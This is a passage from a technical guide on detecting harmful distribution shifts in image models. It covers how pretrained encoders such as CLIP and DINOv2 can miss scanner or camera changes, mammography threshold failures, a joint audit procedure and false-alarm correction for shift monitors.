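Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.4% to 59.0%. This is a loss of 9.4 percentage points, or about 14% of the original accuracy, though the paper describes it as a loss of 9.4%.

For each alteration, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the embeddings moved further. Across the nine alterations, the correlation between average movement and loss of accuracy ranged from 0.89 to 0.94, depending on the classifier, the dataset and the measure of movement. Liu, Jiang and colleagues fitted a line to half of the images and used it to predict accuracy on the other half with little error.

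These results support using embedding monitors for task models built on the same encoder. In both classifiers, the head used the same embeddings whose movement the researchers measured, so an alteration could reduce accuracy only by moving those embeddings. The alterations that moved them the most also tended to reduce accuracy the most.

However, the relation between distance and harm is too loose to convert one into the other with a single factor. With CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, the average radius was 0.084 for compression and 0.108 for defocus. Defocus moved the embeddings about 30% further than compression but reduced accuracy two and a half times as much. Glass blur moved them less than defocus but reduced accuracy more. The study did not test whether a monitor would detect the movement.

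The study provides little evidence about task models that use a different encoder from the monitor. Compression moved the embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14 more than twice as far as those of DINOv2 ViT-L/14, with average radii of 0.084 and 0.038. Defocus moved DINOv2's embeddings farther, with an average radius of 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP. An engineer who monitors a DINOv2-based classifier with CLIP could therefore overestimate the harm from compression and underestimate the harm from defocus. A diagnostic network with its own weights could respond differently from both.

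### Mammography models with outdated thresholds

In well-documented mammography cases, a change of equipment harmed models of the kind hospitals use. In the 2023 study, Roschewitz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 12,285 screening cases and set its decision threshold at the point where sensitivity equaled specificity on 3,221 cases from a Hologic scanner. On 4,152 cases from an IMS Giotto scanner, that threshold gave the Youden index of 0.295 reported earlier, which means that sensitivity and specificity averaged only about 65%. Realigning the scores more than doubled the index, so the outdated threshold was the main problem.

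The predicted probabilities also became less reliable on images from a new scanner. The calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.13 on the reference images to 0.29 on the new ones. Realignment reduced it to 0.14.

The Giotto images came from Hungary and the reference images from the United Kingdom, so both the patients and the scanner differed. In *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance in breast cancer* (2023), the change was a software upgrade to the mammography equipment in a working screening service. After the upgrade, a commercial AI system recalled about three times as many women as before. The system needed a separate threshold for each software version. With these thresholds, it would have recalled 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found.

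The accepted manuscript of the same study also reports that calibrating the threshold lowered the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%. The screening service recalled 5.0% of women. The hypothetical software update at the beginning therefore closely resembles a real case.

An outdated threshold can also make a model flag too few women, which is easier to overlook. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold for a commercial AI system to 22,673 Swiss examinations from three types of machine. The system flagged 23.5% of the Siemens examinations but only 5.0% of the Philips ones, and its sensitivity was 90.5% on Siemens and 65.7% on Philips. A manager who looked only at the number of recalls might have thought the system worked better on the Philips machine.

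The Philips figure is based on just 35 cancers, and its confidence interval runs from 48% to 81%. Different women attended the different sites, but after adjusting for age, breast density and other characteristics, the average score on a 0 to 100 scale was still about 10 points lower on the Philips machine than on the other two. Using a separate threshold for the Philips images raised sensitivity to 77.1%, which recovered only part of the loss.

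The area under the ROC curve can stay the same despite this kind of harm. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's system kept an area of 0.98 when the researchers ran it alongside routine screening at 12 London sites. But with the threshold set on older images, it recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other. Both rates were above target, and the researchers adjusted the threshold after about two weeks. The older images dated from 2016 and the new ones from 2023, so equipment was only one possible cause. In the study's past cases, the recall rate was 10.9% on a newer model of Hologic mammography machine and 6.3% on an older one.

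These studies show harm but don't report whether an embedding monitor would have missed the changes, so we can't place them in either row of the table of four cases.

### No study has yet joined the three measurements

No published study appears to have measured an encoder's invariance, missed detections and harm to the task model on the same images. Guan and Zhou measured detection and harm, but their monitor detected both shifts and they did not measure invariance. Liu, Jiang and colleagues measured how far embeddings moved and the harm to the task model, but did not run a shift test. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* scores detectors separately on harmful and harmless shifts, including shifts in pathology images, but does not compare the invariances of pretrained encoders.

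It is therefore unknown how often encoder invariances cause monitors to miss harmful changes in practice. The theory and the separate measurements show that this can happen, but to estimate how often, a hospital has to test its own monitor and task model together.

### A joint audit

An engineer can run both tests on the same labelled images from the site.

1. List the changes that could plausibly occur, and choose several strengths for each, from barely visible to the worst expected. In a test with JPEG compression, Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that five evenly spaced strengths captured nearly all the movement that a finer grid would. They used JPEG qualities of 30 to 70, so an audit of ordinary camera updates should also include milder compression.
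2. Decide in advance how large a loss counts as harmful and how high a detection rate the monitor must reach.
3. Apply each change to the original images, before the separate preprocessing steps of the monitor and the task model.
4. Draw a window of altered images and a reference set of unaltered images from different patients. Run the complete monitor, repeat this a few hundred times, and record how often it raises an alarm. Do the same with unaltered windows to check the false-alarm rate.
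5. Run the task model on the altered and unaltered versions of every labelled image. Record sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use, as well as the area under the ROC curve.

Labelled collections often have a much higher share of disease cases than routine images do. In the 2023 mammography study, 22.7% of the training images were positive, compared with about 2% of the screening data. The windows in step 4 should match the routine share, or the monitor may respond to the extra disease cases instead of the simulated change. Step 5 can use all the labelled cases, because sensitivity is calculated only on cases with disease and specificity only on cases without it.

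Comparing two versions of the same image makes step 5 more precise. Suppose a change makes the model miss 20 of 400 cancers that it had caught, and catch 4 that it had missed. Sensitivity falls by 4 points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{(20+4)-(20-4)^2/400}}{400}\approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 points. If the altered and unaltered images came from two different groups of 400 patients, with a sensitivity of about 85% before the change, the standard error would be about 2.7 points. The loss could then easily be due to chance.

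This example uses invented numbers for a model that detects skin cancer in photographs. Each week, the monitor tests a window of 500 photographs with a contrastive encoder trained to ignore colour changes. The audit covers two possible task models, one with its own network and one with a fixed head on the monitor's encoder. A change counts as detected if the monitor raises an alarm in at least 80% of windows, and as harmful if the task model's sensitivity falls by at least 3 points.

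| Change | Detection rate (%) | Loss with own network (points) | Case | Loss with shared encoder (points) | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue turned by 10° | 6 | 1 | Missed, harmless | 0 | Missed, harmless |
| Hue turned by 30° | 11 | 9 | Missed, harmful | 1 | Missed, harmless |
| JPEG quality 85 | 8 | 0 | Missed, harmless | 1 | Missed, harmless |
| JPEG quality 40 | 92 | 1 | Detected, harmless | 5 | Detected, harmful |
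| Blur of 1 pixel | 24 | 6 | Missed, harmful | 2 | Missed, harmless |
| Blur of 4 pixels | 99 | 21 | Detected, harmful | 14 | Detected, harmful |

The stronger hue change is dangerous only for the model with its own network. The encoder's invariance hides the change from the monitor, but it also protects the model that shares the encoder. Strong compression hardly affects the model with its own network, so an alarm is in practice false for that model, though it is a useful warning for the one that shares the encoder.

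An engineer can also estimate how much damage each change would do before the first alarm. If $c$ patients with cancer appear in each weekly window, sensitivity falls by $\Delta$, and the monitor detects the change with probability $\beta$ each week, the expected number of extra missed cancers up to and including the week of the first alarm is

$$\frac{c\,\Delta}{\beta}.$$

With ten cancers a week and the model with its own network, this gives about 8.2 for the stronger hue change, 2.5 for the mild blur and 2.1 for the severe blur. The mild blur does slightly more damage than the severe one because it usually goes undetected for several weeks. The formula treats the weekly tests as independent, but they use the same reference set, so an unlucky one can delay the alarm much longer. For the hue change, the first alarm may also be a chance alarm that staff dismiss, because the detection rate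 of 11% is not far above the false-alarm rate of 5%.

An audit covers only the changes on its list, and simulated changes may differ from real ones. Before a planned software update, a hospital can improve the audit by processing the same raw images with the old and new versions, if the manufacturer allows it. The audit also reuses the original labels, so it can't detect a later change in how clinicians define the disease.

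## Choosing encoders and covering what they miss

From a joint audit, a hospital learns which changes its monitor misses and which of them harm the task model. Running the audit on several candidates before committing to one turns it into a way of choosing an encoder:

1. List the changes that would harm the task model, and the weakest strength at which each does so.
2. Check what the monitor's preprocessing deletes. If a harmful change disappears there, alter the preprocessing or detect the change another way, because no encoder can bring it back.
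3. Exclude encoders that developers trained specifically to ignore a change on the list.
4. Run the complete monitor with each remaining encoder, at the window size that the hospital will use.
5. Pick the encoder whose gaps are easiest to cover, and add a second signal for each gap.
6. Divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the signals, then measure the actual rate on unaltered windows.

Step 3 applies to encoders trained on pairs of images from different scanners, and to those fine-tuned to remove a scanner's signature. Training with ordinary colour and blur augmentations is a weaker reason to exclude an encoder, because SimCLR encoders detected most scanner changes despite these augmentations. If an augmentation matches a harmful change, that is a reason to test that change first, at several strengths.

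The best encoder in step 5 may not be the one with the highest average detection rate. Suppose encoder A detects three harmful changes about 97% of the time but a white-balance change only 15% of the time, while encoder B detects all four about 76% of the time. Their averages are almost equal. B is safer if used alone, but a simple test of average colour could catch the white-balance changes that A misses, and A and the test together would then do better than B.

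The highest score is also partly luck. If ten encoders each have a true detection rate of 80% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 84% on average in 200 simulated windows. The hospital should test the chosen encoder again on images it did not use to make the choice.

### How far the training record predicts the gaps

An encoder's training record is a good basis for predicting the effect of changing one part of the training while keeping everything else the same. For example, when Ramos and colleagues added colour changes and blur to the training of an image-text encoder, the encoder lost traces of image processing, as one would predict from the training record.

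The augmentation record is less reliable for ranking trained encoders. For example, SigLIP reveals JPEG compression less clearly than other image-text encoders do, even though its developers used no heavy augmentation.

The strength of the change can matter more than the training method. Ramos and colleagues also probed encoders on ImageNet photographs that others had recaptured at widely different camera settings, with sensor sensitivity from ISO 200 to 12,800. Probes on encoders from all three families identified the settings well above chance. Large exposure errors may therefore be detectable with almost any encoder, and the choice of encoder matters most for subtle changes.

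The training record is therefore useful for deciding what to test first, but it can't replace step 4.

### Second signals compared

| Second signal | What it can catch | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder from another training family | Changes that the first encoder's training suppressed | A second network to run on every image | The two encoders may share a blind spot |
| Earlier layer of the same encoder | Colour, blur, compression and fine texture | Little computation, some storage | Cannot recover what preprocessing deleted |
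| Image statistics | Overall changes in brightness, colour, sharpness and noise | Very little | Responds to new subject matter, misses local changes |
| File and scanner metadata | Recorded changes of device, software or settings | Very little once the site can read the headers | Empty, wrong or missing fields |
| Task-model outputs | Changes in disease frequency or in the model's scores | Almost none | Misses many acquisition changes |

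A second encoder helps most if it was trained differently from the first. Two contrastive encoders trained with the same augmentations are likely to miss the same changes, so a masked autoencoder or an image-text encoder is a better partner for SimCLR. Common descriptions of what an encoder is for can mislead readers about what it misses. The probes recovered a great deal of information about the camera from CLIP embeddings, although Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2026), in *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, suggest CLIP embeddings for comparing the meaning of images and DINOv2 embeddings for general purposes. Their advice concerns checks on image-reconstruction models and doesn't imply that CLIP ignores the camera.

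Reading an earlier layer takes less computation, because the encoder already produces it. Przewięźlikowski, Pyla and colleagues (2023), in *Augmentation-aware Self-supervised Learning with Conditioned Projector*, measured how hard it was to match each photograph with its altered copy at successive stages of a ResNet-50. Matching became easier with depth for blur, colour changes and crops, so the later stages were more invariant. But matching is also hard if a layer places all photographs close together, so an early layer can appear sensitive without separating altered images from unaltered ones. The engineer therefore still has to run the two-sample test on that layer before choosing it as a monitor.

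Image statistics can catch changes that never reach the encoder, provided that the monitor computes them on the original file. A useful set might include:

- the average and standard deviation of brightness
- a histogram for each colour channel
- sharpness, measured by how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ
- noise, measured in areas that should be smooth

A single number can be very sensitive because no unrelated directions dilute it. Suppose average brightness varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a software update raises it by 0.03. With 2,000 reference images and 500 incoming ones, the standard error of the difference is

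$$0.12\sqrt{\frac{1}{2000}+\frac{1}{500}}=0.006,$$

so the update moves the average by five standard errors. But a darker group of subjects or a run of cloudy days could do the same. Average brightness also misses an increase in contrast that leaves the average where it was, which is why the list includes the standard deviation. Sharpness and noise are hard to tell apart, since sharpening an image amplifies its noise.

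Sharpness is worth monitoring even if blur does little direct harm, because blur can hide other changes. Sprunck and colleagues tested whether their method could tell faces from artworks apart from the photographic portraits used to train a reconstruction model. It detected 87% of the artwork faces under mild blur, 73% under moderate blur and 60% under strong blur. These percentages don't carry over to an MMD monitor, because the method works on single images and the whole test set had only 90 images. But blur could also hide a subtle shift from an MMD monitor, because it removes the detail in which the difference would appear.

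Metadata can reveal a change with the first image, without waiting for a window to fill, as when the software version in the header changes from 4.1 to 4.2. A rule that reports such changes also raises no chance alarms, so it doesn't use up any of the allowed false-alarm rate. However, Roschewitz and colleagues point out that metadata monitoring covers only the attributes a site records, and can't detect a change in how common a disease is. They suggest using a second model to predict missing attributes, such as ethnicity, from the image, but the scanner change that the hospital wants to detect could also distort that model's predictions.

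Task-model outputs complement the embeddings well, as the combined output-and-feature detector showed, but they are a less reliable guide to what to do next. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that adjusting a model for a change in disease frequency can badly damage its calibration if the real cause is a change in the images. A shift detected in the outputs is therefore a reason to investigate, but isn't enough on its own to justify recalibrating the model.

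### One test on two embeddings, or two tests

A monitor with two encoders can join their output vectors end to end and run one test, or test each vector separately. Which works better depends on whether both encoders respond to the change.

Joining the vectors adds their squared distances. If images lie about 30 units apart in one embedding and 1 unit apart in the other, the first contributes 900 times as much to the total, and the second encoder has almost no effect. The engineer should first use reference images to rescale each embedding so that the typical distance is the same in both.

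For a rough comparison, assume that the two embeddings are equally noisy and vary independently, and that each test statistic follows a normal distribution. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the expected statistics of the two encoders, in null standard deviations. The joined test adds the signals, while its noise grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$:

$$R_{\text{joined}}=\frac{R_A+R_B}{\sqrt2}.$$

Two separate tests keep each signal undiluted but must each run at 2.5% to hold the joint false-alarm rate at 5%.

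| Signals | Joined test, power (%) | Two separate tests, power (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only one encoder responds ($R_A=0$, $R_B=3$) | 68 | 85 |
| Both respond equally ($R_A=R_B=2$) | 88 | 77 |

Separate tests work well when the hospital added the second encoder to cover a known gap, because only that encoder's embeddings are likely to change. They also show which encoder's embeddings triggered the alarm. Joining the embeddings is better for weak changes that affect both. However, two embeddings of the same image are usually correlated, which adds noise to the joined test and reduces its advantage.

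### Encoders built to keep augmentation information

Developers can change the pretraining to make a gap less likely, instead of covering it afterwards. CASSLE, a method from Przewięźlikowski and colleagues, does this by giving the projection head a description of how each view was altered.

As a simplified example, suppose a photograph has a brightness of 0.5, and the augmentations raise it to 0.7 in one view and lower it to 0.4 in the other. An ordinary projection head doesn't receive the sizes of these changes, so it can't recover the original brightness, and the network can match the views better by ignoring brightness. With CASSLE, the head also receives the changes, +0.2 and −0.1, and can subtract them to get 0.5 for both views. This helps to match the pair and to distinguish it from other photographs, but the subtraction works only if the encoder has kept the brightness of each view.

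In symbols, the head's output changes from $z_i=g(h_i)$ to

$$z_i=g\big([\,h_i,\ \gamma(\omega_i)\,]\big),$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of view $i$, $\omega_i$ lists the augmentation settings, and $\gamma$ is a small network that turns the list into a vector. The square brackets mean that the head receives the two vectors joined together. The list has 14 numbers: four for the crop, four for the colour adjustments, one each for blur, flip and greyscale, and three for the resulting change in average red, green and blue. The contrastive loss stays the same.

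Przewięźlikowski and colleagues checked that the head uses the settings by giving it the wrong ones for one view in each of 5,000 pairs. The average similarity of the pairs fell from 0.95 to 0.91, and similarity was higher with the correct settings in 92% of cases. The encoder was also more sensitive to blur, colour changes and crops than an ordinary MoCo v2 encoder. A larger output from $\gamma$ increased sensitivity, so developers can adjust how sensitive the encoder is.

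Some of the benefit extended to rotation, which was not among the alterations used in training. A linear probe predicted how far each image had been rotated, and adding CASSLE to SimCLR improved the probe's accuracy on nine of 11 datasets. On food photographs, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 79.6%. The gains were less consistent with MoCo v2, where accuracy on flowers fell from 58.3% to 45.1%.

CASSLE adds about 0.1% more parameters during training and none afterwards, because users discard the projection head as usual. The main burden is pretraining a new encoder. For the MoCo v2 version, this took 34 hours on two A100 GPUs with only a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

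A year earlier, Zhang and Ma (2022), in *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning*, had also supplied augmentation settings to the projection head, and had used a multi-stage loss to limit each invariance to part of the network. Their method divides the encoder into four stages and applies a contrastive loss after each. The views for the first loss differ by a crop and one other augmentation, and each later loss adds one more. Only the final loss therefore rewards ignoring the augmentation added last, so a monitor could look for that change in the output of an earlier stage. The earlier stages may still lose some information about it, because the final loss also adjusts them during training.

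The multi-branch encoder of Xiao and colleagues gives each augmentation its own embedding space. In the rotation space, two views are a positive pair only if they come from the same photograph and have the same rotation. Views of that photograph at other angles are negatives, so this branch has to encode the angle while ignoring colour changes. Another space treats all views of a photograph as positive pairs. The branches share most of their network.

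In the rotation experiment described earlier, a probe on this shared network identified the angle with 65.2% accuracy, against 43.3% for an ordinary MoCo v2 encoder trained with the same rotations. A monitor could test each space separately, and an alarm in the colour space alone would suggest that colour had changed. However, Xiao and colleagues built spaces only for colour, rotation and texture. They also trained with blur and crops but gave these no space of their own, so the published method has no specific means of detecting a camera that drifts out of focus.

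Neither Przewięźlikowski and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues tested their encoders in shift monitoring; they measured recognition and sensitivity to artificial alterations. Zhang and Ma evaluated their method on classification, object detection and segmentation. Greater sensitivity may not give a monitor more power, because an encoder that records colour also picks up ordinary colour differences between images, which add noise to the test.

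A masked autoencoder may offer similar benefits without a special training method. Przewięźlikowski and colleagues compared CASSLE with SparK, which trains a ResNet-50 to fill in masked parts of images. SparK was more sensitive to all three kinds of alteration but much worse at recognition, with 74.3% accuracy on flowers against 86.5% for CASSLE. Lower accuracy is a serious drawback in a task model, but it matters less in an encoder that a hospital uses only for monitoring.

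### The case for invariance

A sensitive encoder also flags harmless changes, and most camera updates may be harmless. Suppose a group of clinics makes six harmless updates a year and undergoes one harmful change every two years. It checks each window monthly at the 5% level and can choose between a sensitive encoder that detects 95% of all changes and an invariant one that detects 70% of the harmful changes and 10% of the harmless ones.

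| Per year | Sensitive encoder | Invariant encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes detected | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Alarms from harmless updates | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| Alarms by chance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share of alarms that signal harm | 7% | 23% |

With the sensitive encoder, 13 of every 14 alarms turn up no harmful change, so staff may come to ignore some of them. If they follow up fewer than about 74% of its alarms, they find fewer harmful changes than they would by following up every alarm from the invariant encoder.

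If staff do investigate every alarm, the choice depends on how bad it is to miss a harmful change. Each year, the sensitive encoder catches 0.125 more harmful changes and causes 5.1 more needless investigations. It is worth using if missing one harmful change is worse than $5.1/0.125$, or about 41, needless investigations. That could easily be true in cancer screening, but probably isn't for software that sorts holiday photographs.

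The task also determines which invariances are acceptable. A model that counts vehicles at a junction has to work in orange evening light, so a monitor that responds to colour would raise an alarm at every sunset. A model that diagnoses skin lesions may depend on colour, so a monitor insensitive to it would be dangerous. Even for the same task, the acceptable invariances can differ between models, as the invented audit showed.

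Developers value invariance because it can help recognition. When Xiao and colleagues added texture-sensitive features to features invariant to all their augmentations, accuracy on corrupted photographs fell from 48.0% to 44.1%. Rotation-sensitive features raised it to 52.6%, so sensitivity can also help recognition.

A hospital can often keep a sensitive monitor if it makes each alarm easier to investigate. If an alarm coincides with a new software version in the file headers, staff know the likely cause and can go straight to measuring harm. If the update proves harmless, they should replace the reference set with images from the new version. Otherwise the same update will set off an alarm every month and could hide the next change. They should not automate this replacement, because a slow, harmful drift would then gradually become part of the baseline.

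### False alarms from several tests and repeated checks

Each added signal can trigger its own false alarms. Three independent tests, each at the 5% level, raise at least one false alarm in $1-0.95^3$, or 14.3%, of checks on unchanged data. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, so for a joint level of 5%, each of the three runs at the 1.67% level. It works even if the tests are correlated, because the chance that at least one raises a false alarm can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

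The shares don't have to be equal. A hospital could give 3% to the main embedding test and 1% each to sharpness and the task model's outputs, as long as it chooses these shares before looking at the results.

The correction covers one check, but a monitor runs repeatedly. Over twelve independent monthly checks at a joint level of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 0.46.$$

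If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93% with 52 independent weekly checks. A real monitor's checks are not fully independent because they share a reference set, and an unrepresentative reference set tends to cause several false alarms together. With monthly checks, the expected number of false alarms is 0.6 a year, whether or not the checks are independent.

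To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, a hospital could divide the significance threshold again by twelve, which would set it at 0.14% for each of the three tests. A permutation test would need at least 720 shuffles to produce a p-value that low, and several thousand for a stable result.

Stricter levels reduce power. Take a change that moves a normally distributed test statistic by 2.5 standard deviations:

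| Level of each test | Purpose | Power (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | One test, one check | 80 |
| 1.67% | Three tests, one check | 65 |
| 0.14% | Three tests, twelve checks | 31 |

Using the last row's setting means giving up a lot to avoid a false alarm every 20 months or so. Many hospitals would do better to accept the 46% and plan for the investigation. Another option is to act only when two successive windows raise an alarm. This reduces false alarms considerably, but it delays every true alarm by at least one window. Because the windows share a reference set, the reduction is also smaller than multiplying 5% by 5% suggests.

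A second signal should cover a gap that the audit found. Adding ten signals as a precaution would leave each of the 11 tests a significance level of 0.45% and make the monitor worse at detecting changes it already caught well.

### What to recheck after an update

An audit's results apply to one combination of encoder, preprocessing and task model. Replacing any of the three makes some results out of date.

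| What changes | What stops being valid | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder weights | Stored embeddings, principal components, whitening, kernel width, frozen probes and detection rates | Embed the reference images again, refit every later step and repeat the detection tests |
| The monitor's preprocessing | All of the above, and the list of changes that preprocessing deletes | Do the same, and compare preprocessed images with and without each simulated change |
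| Task model | Reference outputs and the measurements of harm | Collect new reference outputs and repeat the harm tests |
| Scanner or camera software | The reference set, and possibly the task model's threshold | Measure harm first, then decide whether to replace the reference set |

The hospital needs to keep the original reference images so it can embed them again if it changes encoders, since it can't convert one encoder's embeddings into another's. Comparing old embeddings with new ones would set off an alarm on unchanged data, or fail if the vectors had different lengths. Embedding a reference set of 2,000 images again takes little computing time.

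Preprocessing can change unintentionally. A new version of a software library might resize images by a different method, which can leave traces in the embeddings, as Ramos and colleagues found. The monitor might then report a shift caused by its own software. To catch this, an engineer can save a hundred original files with their embeddings, reprocess them after every software update, and check that the new embeddings match the saved ones up to rounding.

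Replacing the task model can make a harmless blind spot dangerous, even though the monitor's detection rates stay the same. This is most likely when the old model shared the monitor's frozen encoder and the new one has its own weights. The hospital then has to repeat the harm tests for every change the monitor misses, including those it previously accepted as safe.
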